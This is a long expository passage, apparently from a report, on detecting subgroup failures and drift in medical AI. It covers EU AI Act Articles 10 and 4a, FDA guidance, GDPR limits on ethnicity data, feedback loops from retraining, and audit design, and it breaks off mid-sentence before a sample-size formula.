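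A test set might contain 1,000 X-rays labelled "collapsed lung", 800 of them taken after doctors had inserted a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. A model that partly relies on the tube might detect 98% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated ones. Its overall sensitivity would be 88%, but it would miss half of the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. Comparing results for men and women, or for old and young patients, may not reveal this problem.

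An examiner who suspects such a problem can ask doctors to list the important kinds of case and label them in the test data. That works only for kinds the doctors think of. Reading the cases the model missed can reveal others, such as patients without drains, but a rare kind may produce too few misses for anyone to notice a pattern.

Software can search more widely for groups of images with many errors. One approach checks every combination of the recorded attributes. Another takes the list of numbers that a neural network produces for each image, groups images with similar lists and looks for groups with many errors. The second approach can find a failure that matches no recorded attribute, but somebody then has to look at the images and work out what they have in common before a hospital can collect more cases of that kind.

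Automatic searches produce many false alarms. Ten attributes with four values each give 40 groups defined by one attribute and 720 defined by two. At a 5% error rate, about 38 of these 760 groups would appear to fail even if the model worked equally well for everyone. If each group had 50 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, and the groups were independent, the lowest measured sensitivity would typically be about 75% by chance alone.

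The best protection against chance findings is to search for failing groups in one part of the test data and confirm the results in another. A group that looked bad only by chance will usually return to about 90% on new patients, while a real failure will persist. Confirmation also needs enough cases, so small groups may require collecting more data.

Recent results support both searching for gaps and being cautious about the ones found. Some methods in the *ShortKit-ML* comparison raised false alarms, but the gaps reported in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* shrank after balanced training, which would be unlikely if they were only noise.

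### What developers disclose

A buyer can check few of these things from published studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), the *European Radiology* review described earlier, found that only 77 of 545 studies gave both patient numbers and results for any demographic group. Such reporting is rarest for race and ethnicity.

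| Attribute | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies also giving results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group, and the review found no significant link with funding by the manufacturer.

Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a product could perform for a group without contradicting its published score:

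S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients (strictly, of the sick patients). The formula assumes that every miss falls on that group. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product, had an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies in the review, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group making up 14% of the patients, it could be zero. These figures are the lowest that are arithmetically possible, and the review does not suggest that any product performs so badly.

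Even studies that record sex may be too small to compare men with women. For tuberculosis, the reviewers calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 infected patients of each sex. They judged 14 of 21 datasets likely to be too small. One had 3,047 patients, but so few had tuberculosis that it would have needed about 85,000 patients of each sex.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched the US register of clinical trials for entries linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found trials for 34 devices. Nine of the 34 trials reported any analysis by subgroup, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or serious illness.

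The title makes the finding sound more certain than it is. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically look for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary in full, and had no access to manufacturers' private tests. They found only three radiology devices with registered trials, while Walston and colleagues found hundreds of published radiology studies, many on products sold in Europe. Both counts can be right, because a study of diagnostic accuracy does not have to be a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also say that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean the regulator's oversight is poor.

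Few of the FDA's public summaries of AI medical devices give demographic details or assess bias. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found demographic details for 4.5% of them and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If half of those 300 people were ill, and a tenth of the ill people belonged to a subgroup, the test would include 15 ill people from that subgroup. Even if the device missed none of them, its true miss rate for the subgroup could still be about 18%.

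None of these counts shows that a device harms anyone. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, says that missing subgroup results should be taken as "uncertainty rather than confirmed harm". Showing that a device performs unequally requires tests that measure its performance in different groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review of medical imaging in the United States, found that several systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. Showing harm also requires evidence that a patient received worse care because of a wrong output.

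Independent tests can reduce some of the uncertainty. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which a sepsis warning system used in more than half of US hospitals missed 67% of patients with sepsis. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven commercial products on the same chest X-rays, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Testing the products on the same patients removes the differences in patient mix that make manufacturers' separate studies hard to compare. A hospital choosing between products should ask each manufacturer how many patients in each important subgroup had the disease and how many of those the product missed, when tested at the threshold it will use in practice and at a site that supplied no training data.

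## Legal duties and the use of sensitive personal data

Manufacturers publish few subgroup results partly because few rules require them to. The EU's AI Act will require some of the checks described so far from December 2027. In the United States, the FDA asks device makers for similar evidence, mostly through recommendations. Privacy law complicates the European duties. Companies need some information about ethnicity to tell whether a device fails more often for one ethnic group, but EU law normally forbids them to process it.

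### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act governs the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. Its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Under the European Commission's text of the Act as amended in July 2026, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. They must also find any gaps in the data that prevent them from complying, and work out how to address those gaps.

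Article 10 also covers the choice of label. Providers must state what they assume the data measure and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Under such a rule, the company whose software chose patients for extra care would have had to state that it used medical costs as a measure of illness and that insurers had collected the claims data to make payments. A written assumption is easier to challenge, although the article doesn't require anyone outside the company to challenge it.

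Datasets must also suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative". Providers must avoid errors and missing data "to the best extent possible". The Act sets no number for "sufficiently", which depends on the intended purpose. A collection of chest scans with 20 examples of a rare deadly condition might be sufficient for software that measures heart size, but not for software meant to find that condition. The words "to the best extent possible" apply only to errors and completeness. On that reading, showing that it did its best can excuse a provider for some wrong labels but not for an unrepresentative dataset.

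A provider may combine several datasets to meet these requirements. If one hospital's data include too few women, a second hospital's data can add more. But if most of the second hospital's patients are ill and most of the first's are healthy, the model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the illness, as the COVID-19 models did. The combined data could then include the right number of women and still contain a dangerous bias, which the provider would have to look for separately.

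For systems built without training, Article 10 covers only the test data. An example is an expert system that applies rules written by doctors. One rule might treat a pulse oximeter reading above 92% as safe, which would miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. The system has no training data to examine, but testing it against blood samples from patients with a range of skin tones could reveal the fault. Article 10 therefore still covers the most useful check, but not the studies on which the doctors based their rules.

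### Which systems, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on whether a system counts as high-risk because of a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act or a product law listed in Annex I, which has two sections.

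| Example | Place in the Act | What will apply |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients, safety components in the electricity supply | Annex III | Article 10, from 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Article 10, from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B | Machinery rules that reflect Article 10, by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Future vehicle and aviation rules that take Article 10 into account, with no fixed date |

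Article 10 will therefore not directly bind the maker of an automatic braking system. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery out of Section A, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

The July regulation left medical devices in Section A, but this could still change. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national officials, describes a separate proposal to move them to Section B as well and adapt the medical device rules to give the same protection. The July regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited.

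Products already on sale are exempt from Article 10 until their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first unit of a scan reader in the EU in July 2028, it can keep selling that model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hospital that buys a device in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale, because the company may not have been required to examine the data used to build it.

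The regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component", which is used to decide whether an AI system built into a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control do not qualify. For example, the definition would cover software that stops lift doors from closing on somebody, but not software that sends the nearest lift to reduce waiting times.

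Because the provider decides what a system is for, it might be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union limited that risk by keeping a second test, under which a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. Diagnostic software is often a medical device in its own right, in which case its classification does not depend on this definition.

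### The draft standards on bias and datasets

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting standards on managing bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284). Standards are voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed one and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

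Both drafts are late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the committee aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed both as under development. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives November 2026 as the date of an English draft of the bias standard, but that date alone doesn't show that the enquiry has begun.

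To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the usual final vote. The committee will then address the comments in the next version, so the first edition could still contain a weakness that reviewers pointed out. A negative enquiry does not always cause a long delay. ETUC reported that the companion standard on quality management failed to win enough support in an enquiry that ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The standard still appeared among the published standards in July.

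In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who leads the working group writing the standards, outlined the drafts as they stood in June 2025. The bias standard covered how bias appears, how to assess it in datasets, how to reduce it in raw data and labels and, separately, how to reduce the effects of any bias that remains. The dataset standard covered data from planning through labelling and release to retirement, as well as the independence of test data. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* adds that the dataset standard defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

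These outlines match the stages of the data pipeline well, but they set no limits, such as a maximum gap in sensitivity between groups. In June 2025, the group was still asking for help with measures of bias. The scope of the bias standard could also be too narrow, because it covers bias that the provider and the user of a system do not want "according to their specification". The software that predicted medical costs met its specification, so a company could argue that the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score was outside the standard, even though Article 10 would still apply to it.

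Legal scholars object to leaving such matters to standards bodies. *Standardised bias?* argues that the Act requires these bodies to make hard value judgements about bias. One such judgement is how many missed tumours in one group would justify more false alarms in another, and engineers have no special authority to make it. A standard can still specify how to count the missed tumours in each group, which is what a safety examiner needs most.

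### What the FDA expects

The FDA looks mainly at the performance of the finished device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled their data, explain how the data represent the intended patients, keep test data independent of development data, and report results by subgroup. These steps would still be only recommendations in a final version. The agency had not finished its work on AI guidance by October 2026, when, Taylor reported, it made the subject a priority for the following 12 months.

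Some US device rules do bind manufacturers. The rule for medical image analyzers, programs that mark suspicious areas in a scan, requires a test set with enough cases from each important patient group to estimate the program's performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. These groups include those defined by how the images were taken, so a company cannot test its program on images from only one type of scanner. This requirement is more specific than "sufficiently representative", but it applies to test data, not training data.

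The American approach can catch a poor result whatever its cause. Article 10 requires a provider to look for the cause earlier, when fixing it may still be cheap. For buyers, the Act's Article 13 may matter as much, because it will require instructions for use to give a system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Without a firm duty to publish, companies tend not to report demographic details, even where the law lets them use the data. American law has no general ban on processing ethnicity data, yet few of the FDA's public summaries of AI devices give such details.

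### The dilemma of measuring sensitive differences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of special category data, which include health, ethnic origin and genetic data, unless an exception applies. An examiner of medical or road data can therefore face a dilemma, which rests on these premises:

1. Some devices make more dangerous errors for people of a particular ethnic origin or with a particular health condition.
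2. An examiner can measure such a difference only by knowing, or estimating, who belongs to the group.
3. That usually requires somebody to collect and hold sensitive data about real people.
4. Holding the data exposes those people to leaks, misuse and discrimination.

If all four are true, the same people must either suffer unmeasured injuries or accept a new privacy risk so that the injuries can be measured.

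Research on pulse oximeters strongly supports the first two premises. If the researchers had not known which patients were Black, they would have seen only the average error rate for all patients.

Examiners need to hold some sensitive data, but less than it first appears. If a comparison needs about 680 sick patients from each of two groups, as in the earlier calculation, the examiner must know the ethnicity of those 1,360 people, not of everyone in a training set of 300,000. Correcting the difference can require more of this data, because developers who give extra weight to one group's examples must know which training examples belong to it. They could also correct it by recruiting more patients at clinics that serve the group, without recording anyone's ethnicity.

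The GDPR also makes an exception when patients give explicit consent. This works well for a study of a thousand volunteers. But the patients who most distrust the health system may refuse, and if they also reach the clinic later and sicker, the test for bias will miss these more serious cases.

The privacy risk depends heavily on how many people's data a company holds and for how long. Keeping 1,360 records for six months amounts to 680 person-years of exposure, while keeping 300,000 records for ten years amounts to 3 million, more than 4,000 times as much. Companies therefore usually have options between collecting no data and keeping a permanent register. Article 4a of the AI Act is meant to allow small, temporary collections and prevent large, long-term ones.

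### The six conditions of Article 4a

Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. It replaced a similar paragraph in Article 10. The permission has applied since July 2026, well before the duties take effect, so that providers can prepare. They must meet all six conditions, illustrated here with a company that wants to test a chest-scan model by ethnicity.

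| Condition | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try the alternatives first, or show why they would fail |
| Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the data out of its other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Let only authorised staff see the data, and log each use |
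| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Send no patient records to an outside auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| Written reasons | Record why ethnicity was strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

Article 4a's ban on transfers protects patients but makes independent checks harder. A hospital usually knows its patients' ethnicity and the manufacturer knows the model, but neither may give the sensitive records to the other. The manufacturer can instead send the model to the hospital, which runs it and shares only a table of detected and missed cases. The article's wording does not make clear whether a cloud company that only stores the records counts as another party.

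Deleting the ethnicity data after correcting a gap also makes periodic audits harder, because the company cannot repeat the comparison after an update without collecting the data again. It can keep the summary table, the test procedure and the list of hospitals that took part.

Developers will get little technical help in interpreting the article's hardest terms. Davenport told the standards community in 2025 that the working group was not standardising the permission, partly because it lacked the expertise, and asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" or "cannot be effectively fulfilled". A provider will have to explain in the written record why it meets these conditions, and a data protection authority may later disagree.

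### A wider permission without a duty

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the same six conditions apply. A hospital could use the permission to check a purchased scan reader for bias with its own patients' data. The developer of a language model that people ask about symptoms could use it even if the model is not high-risk.

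The paragraph then states that it creates no obligation to look for bias or correct it. Providers of high-risk systems still have the duty under Article 10, and deployers that control the input data must make sure the data are sufficiently representative. Article 4a lets the developer of a health chatbot outside the high-risk categories check for bias but does not require it to. A reasonable argument for this is that a duty would push thousands of small companies to collect ethnicity data they have no good way to protect. The drawback is that companies with the least interest in finding a problem can lawfully avoid looking, and the sparse American reporting suggests that many will.

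Car makers may not have this permission. The amended Act lists the only articles that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 4a is not among them. On a literal reading, a company that wants to compare how often a braking system misses pedestrians of different ethnicities must find another exception in the GDPR. A court might read the Act more broadly, since lawmakers said they aimed to extend the permission to other AI systems. Until the question is settled, testing with consenting volunteers is safer.

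### Positions on the permission

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justify the permission by calling bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows exceptions. The two main data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, accepted the aim in a joint opinion of January 2026. But they wanted lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity and to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could have serious effects. The European Commission had described its proposal that month as allowing processing "to the extent necessary". The final text uses "strictly necessary" in both paragraphs, which is closer to the authorities' view.

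Ethnicity data might be "necessary" because they are the most convenient way to find a gap, but they are "strictly necessary" only if no less intrusive method would find it well enough.

*Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2023) concludes that in many circumstances the GDPR prevents organisations from using special category data to test for discrimination, and sets out the arguments for and against a new exception. An exception would let organisations find discrimination they cannot currently detect. But storing the data can itself invade people's privacy, criminals may steal the data, and a company might use an audit as a pretext for collecting them. If enforced, Article 4a's limits on re-use and its deletion rule would address much of the worry about pretexts, but no rule can remove the risk of theft while the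 data exist.

*Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report by Balayn and Gürses for the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network, argues more broadly that focusing on correcting datasets turns social and political problems into technical ones and leaves technology companies to solve them. The report predates Article 4a, but its criticism applies to a provider that treats a passed bias test as proof that its product should be used. The criticism is weaker against measuring a physical error such as an oximeter's, because a hospital's ignorance of that error does not help patients with dark skin, regardless of who discovers it.

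### Proxies, synthetic data and anonymised data

Article 4a requires a company to consider alternatives, and each of them works for some checks and fails for others.

A proxy estimates group membership from something else, such as a patient's name or postcode. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% for one group and 96% for everyone else. Of the sick patients whom the proxy assigns to the group, 60% really belong to it, as do 3% of those it assigns to the rest. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

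measured gap = true gap × (0.60 − 0.03) = 26 × 0.57 ≈ 15 percentage points

The gap still shows up when measured with the proxy, but it looks little more than half its actual size. Detecting this smaller gap also takes about three times as many patients. The error could be even larger if the members whom the proxy misses differ from the rest, for example because they live in richer areas and get better care.

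Using a proxy may not avoid the legal problem either. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal somebody's sexual orientation are special category data. The same reasoning suggests that a list of patients' estimated ethnicities needs the same protection as a list of their actual ones. It is often scientifically better to measure something closer to the cause. For an oximeter, skin tone matters more than ethnicity, and the FDA asks for it directly in its draft guidance. A record of skin tone might still count as revealing ethnic origin, but it would allow a more accurate assessment of safety.

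Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. They contain only the differences between groups that their makers built in or a generator learned from real patients' data. If a company copies 1,000 white patients' records and changes the ethnicity to Black, an oximeter's readings will be equally accurate in both sets, so the test will miss any gap in accuracy between real patients. A generator trained on real Black patients' records could reproduce the gap, but someone would first have to process those records.

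Artificial cases work when the examiner wants to test the effect of changing one thing. The examiner can write a description of an invented patient with chest pain, change only the ethnicity, and see whether a language model gives different advice, without using any real person's data. Similarly, a simulator can test a detector on the same pedestrian at dusk with different skin tones, although the result is only as good as the simulation of light and camera.

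Anonymised data no longer identify anyone and fall outside the GDPR. The bias check depends on the ethnicity column, so deleting it does not help. A table of results by group is more useful, because the manufacturer only needs to know how many cases the device missed in each group. However, small groups can disappear from these tables. If five hospitals each have 8 sick patients from one group, and each hides any count below 10 to prevent identification, the results for all 40 patients are lost. Cryptographic methods can add up the five counts and give the manufacturer the total of 40 without revealing any single hospital's figure.

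The company can sensibly ask hospitals for tables first, then use a proxy as a warning signal. If the proxy finds a gap, or if there is a physical reason to expect a gap that the proxy could miss, the company has a strong case for collecting real data under Article 4a. The failed attempts also provide the written reasons the company must give under the article.

### Checks that need no sensitive data

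Many of the most serious faults are unrelated to ethnicity or health status. To check whether a braking system fails on unlit roads, an examiner needs to know the time of day and whether the streetlights were on. The ink marks and rulers that misled skin-cancer models are visible in the photographs, and the strongest cues in the ISIC 2019 audit were collection year and image size. Comparing hospitals, scanners and camera models requires only a record of each image's source. Age and sex are personal data, but the GDPR does not list them as special categories, so a developer can check whether a detector misses children more often than adults without relying on Article 4a.

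In medicine, scans and diagnoses are health data, so a company needs a lawful basis for using them no matter what it wants to check. Once it has one, adding the scanner model to each record creates little further risk to the patient, but adding ethnicity creates more.

Privacy law is therefore a poor reason to skip most of the checks, and developers can start with those checks while they work out whether they need more sensitive data. If the evidence points to a sensitive attribute, they should go on to examine it. For example, a comparison of hospitals that all used the same oximeter would have found no difference between them, and the device would have continued to miss low oxygen in Black patients at every one.

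## Feedback loops and periodic audits

A system can pass every check before release and still become dangerous later. Hospitals buy new scanners, laboratories change their methods, and the mix of patients shifts. Researchers call such changes drift. Developers also release new versions of a model, and a system in use can alter the records they will use to train the next version.

### How unchanged systems get worse

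Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. The table gives results from before release, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| What the system predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
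| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from CT and MR images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope below 1 means that predicted risks are too extreme, so high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. In the ward and sepsis systems, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while the AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the decline in calibration late.

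The decline was much more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in patients' demographics. On the wards, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly absent when the model ran. These associations come from four systems at one organisation, so they do not prove the cause. But a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses in the specialist clinics took two to eight weeks to arrive.

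The definition of a label sometimes changes. Doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old one perform erratically when evaluated against the new one, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

### How a successful warning spoils the next model

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data on which developers later train or test it. Here is how that can happen with a model that warns of death in intensive care:

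1. A thousand patients arrive with the same pattern of blood pressure and test results. Under usual care, 300 of them would die. The model predicts a 30% risk and raises an alarm for all of them, because the hospital's threshold is 20%.
2. Staff respond with extra treatment, which saves 150 of the 300.
3. The hospital's records now contain 1,000 patients with this pattern and 150 deaths. Nothing distinguishes the 150 whom treatment saved from patients who were never in danger, so their alarms look false.
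4. Developers retrain the model on these records. It learns a risk of 15%, which is below the threshold, and stops raising the alarm.
5. The next 1,000 patients with the pattern get usual care, and 300 die.

The loop can also create a bias between groups. Suppose staff respond less often to alarms for one group and save only 30 of its 300 endangered patients. If the model can tell the groups apart, it learns a risk of 27% for that group and 15% for the better-treated group, although both were in equal danger. It then stops raising alarms for the better-treated group.

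Diagnostic systems can create a feedback loop by influencing who gets tested. If a scan reader misses early tumours in one group, fewer of those patients have a biopsy, and the hospital records the missed patients as healthy. Similarly, a car maker that saves footage only when its detector reports a pedestrian will collect few examples of the pedestrians it misses.

### The simulation of intensive-care models

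Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured the effect of such loops in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if hospitals acted on a model's predictions.

An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. To simulate retraining, the researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model on one period and applied it to the next, where they changed a share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warnings had worked. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They set the threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%, so any decline in performance would appear as more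 false alarms.

| Scenario | Result in the 2023 study |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death | Lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| Building a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

A model that predicts kidney injury affects a later model that predicts death, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. When hospitals use both models at once, acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other prediction out of date.

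These percentages are relative. In the 2022 version, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, a loss of 39%, when only one in 20 correct warnings prevented a death. False alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The loss in specificity is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and prevented deaths may not explain all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared died of neglect. Keeping sensitivity at 90% with these unexpected deaths in the data requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

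The 2022 version tried dropping patients whose treatment the model had influenced and, separately, giving the model an extra input that marked them. Neither fix fully restored performance, and both need a record of which warnings staff acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking those patients promptly.

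A hospital rarely knows how often its warnings prevent harm, so the simulation had to assume a range of rates. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, used surveys and patient charts to study 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that predicts deterioration at a Toronto hospital. They judged that their observations best matched a simulation in which about 10% of warnings prevent the outcome. At that rate, each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. The loop may therefore be slower in practice than the intensive-care simulation suggests. As with the ink marks, however, a small change in AUC can mean many extra errors.

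The Toronto team also found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the damage. In the worked example, this would remove all 850 survivors and leave 150 patients, all of whom died. A model trained on them would learn a risk of 100%. The ranking of patients might improve, but doctors could not use the predicted risks as they stand.

### Untreated patients and random samples

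One way to avoid the feedback loop is to look only at patients whom doctors did not treat in response to a warning, since the model did not alter their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is valid. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is misleading. The paper instead compares predicted and actual risk among untreated patients with similar predictions.

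Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for some untreated patients. If doctors chose whom to treat using only the prediction, about 30% of these patients should suffer the harm. If doctors also treated those who looked sickest, the figure might be 20%. Monitoring can still work if that 10-point difference stays constant, because a later rise from 20% to 28% would then indicate a real change. Monitoring could fail if doctors changed how they chose patients.

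However, untreated patients are a poor basis for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers need a holdout set, a random sample of patients for whom doctors never see a risk score. These patients get usual care, and developers retrain the model only on their records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that the sample also works like a clinical trial of the warnings, because patients are held out at random.

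The holdout set must be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it loses the benefit of the score. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used synthetic data to estimate the best size, which was about 10,300 women with one method and 13,300 with another. Even a set that large could be too small for a subgroup. If 5% of 10,000 women belong to the group and 2.4% of them develop the condition, the holdout set contains only 12 cases from that group.

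*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing which patients go without a model's score. Simple random sampling gives the most representative data, but it withholds a possibly useful score from patients without asking them. Holding out whole hospitals makes care depend on where a patient lives. Volunteers can consent, but they may differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Where going without a score could cause serious harm, the researchers say that even consent may not justify withholding it. This probably applies to sepsis warnings.

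Examiners of diagnostic systems can often break the loop by adding extra checks. A hospital can send a random sample of the scans that the system cleared to a second radiologist, so that finding a missed tumour doesn't depend on the system's output. Suppose 2% of patients are ill and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A random sample of 1,000 cleared scans would then contain only about two missed cases. Sampling more heavily from scores just below the threshold would probably find more, and weighting each result by the inverse of the scan's chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling. Similarly, a car maker can have people label random stretches of footage, whether or not the detector reported a person.

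### Monitoring, periodic audits and re-audits

Continuous monitoring, periodic audits, and re-audits need different data. Continuous monitoring tracks a few signals all the time, while a periodic audit repeats a fuller examination on a schedule. A re-audit follows a defined change, such as a new model version or camera, and should finish before the changed system goes into general use.

| | Earlier checks to repeat | Data |
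|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Missing values, delays and alarm rates by subgroup and device; calibration as outcomes arrive | All current cases, with treated and untreated patients kept apart |
| Periodic audit | Subgroup counts against current users; label checks against a separate source; sensitivity at the threshold in use | A random sample of recent cases, including ones the system cleared |
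| Re-audit after a change | Group counts after cleaning, shortcut ranking and leakage checks on any new training data; errors of the old and new versions by subgroup | New training data, an untouched test set, and cases from the new device or site |

A stored test set lets developers compare two versions on the same cases. It cannot show whether patients have changed since it was collected. Repeated use also turns it into validation data, so developers need to add new cases.

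Retraining can improve a model overall while helping some groups more than others. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested this on glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They trained models to predict weeks with repeated severe high blood sugar and compared several ways of updating them. The table gives the average gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

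| Update method | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Newest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The researchers conclude that retraining on the newest batch alone consistently widened the gaps, but in these averages that method had the smallest gap between the sexes and the largest between age groups. The models were also weak, with average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.65. Developers still have good reason to compare every relevant subgroup after an update, because a better result for one attribute did not guarantee a better result for another.

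Changing a model's design can have similar effects. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly. On a dataset of 15.9 million answers, the most accurate model had an AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. It also had the largest difference between poorer students and the rest, 0.023 compared with 0.018 on a scale where 0 means no difference. Removing the part of the model that estimates each question's difficulty eliminated both the gain in accuracy and the extra bias.

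On a second dataset, the four models were about equally accurate, and none showed a significant difference by area deprivation. The study does not concern physical safety, and its largest bias did not obviously leave anyone worse off. Overall AUC rose by at least 4 points while the gap between the groups grew by half a point, so predictions for poorer students probably improved too. A re-audit should therefore report each group's error rate before and after the change, as well as the gap.

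### How long to wait between audits

The right interval depends on how quickly a subgroup produces confirmed cases. Suppose a system's sensitivity was 95% at release and the examiner wants to detect a fall to 85%. With p₀ as the old sensitivity and p₁ as the new one, the usual normal approximation gives the number of sick patients needed:

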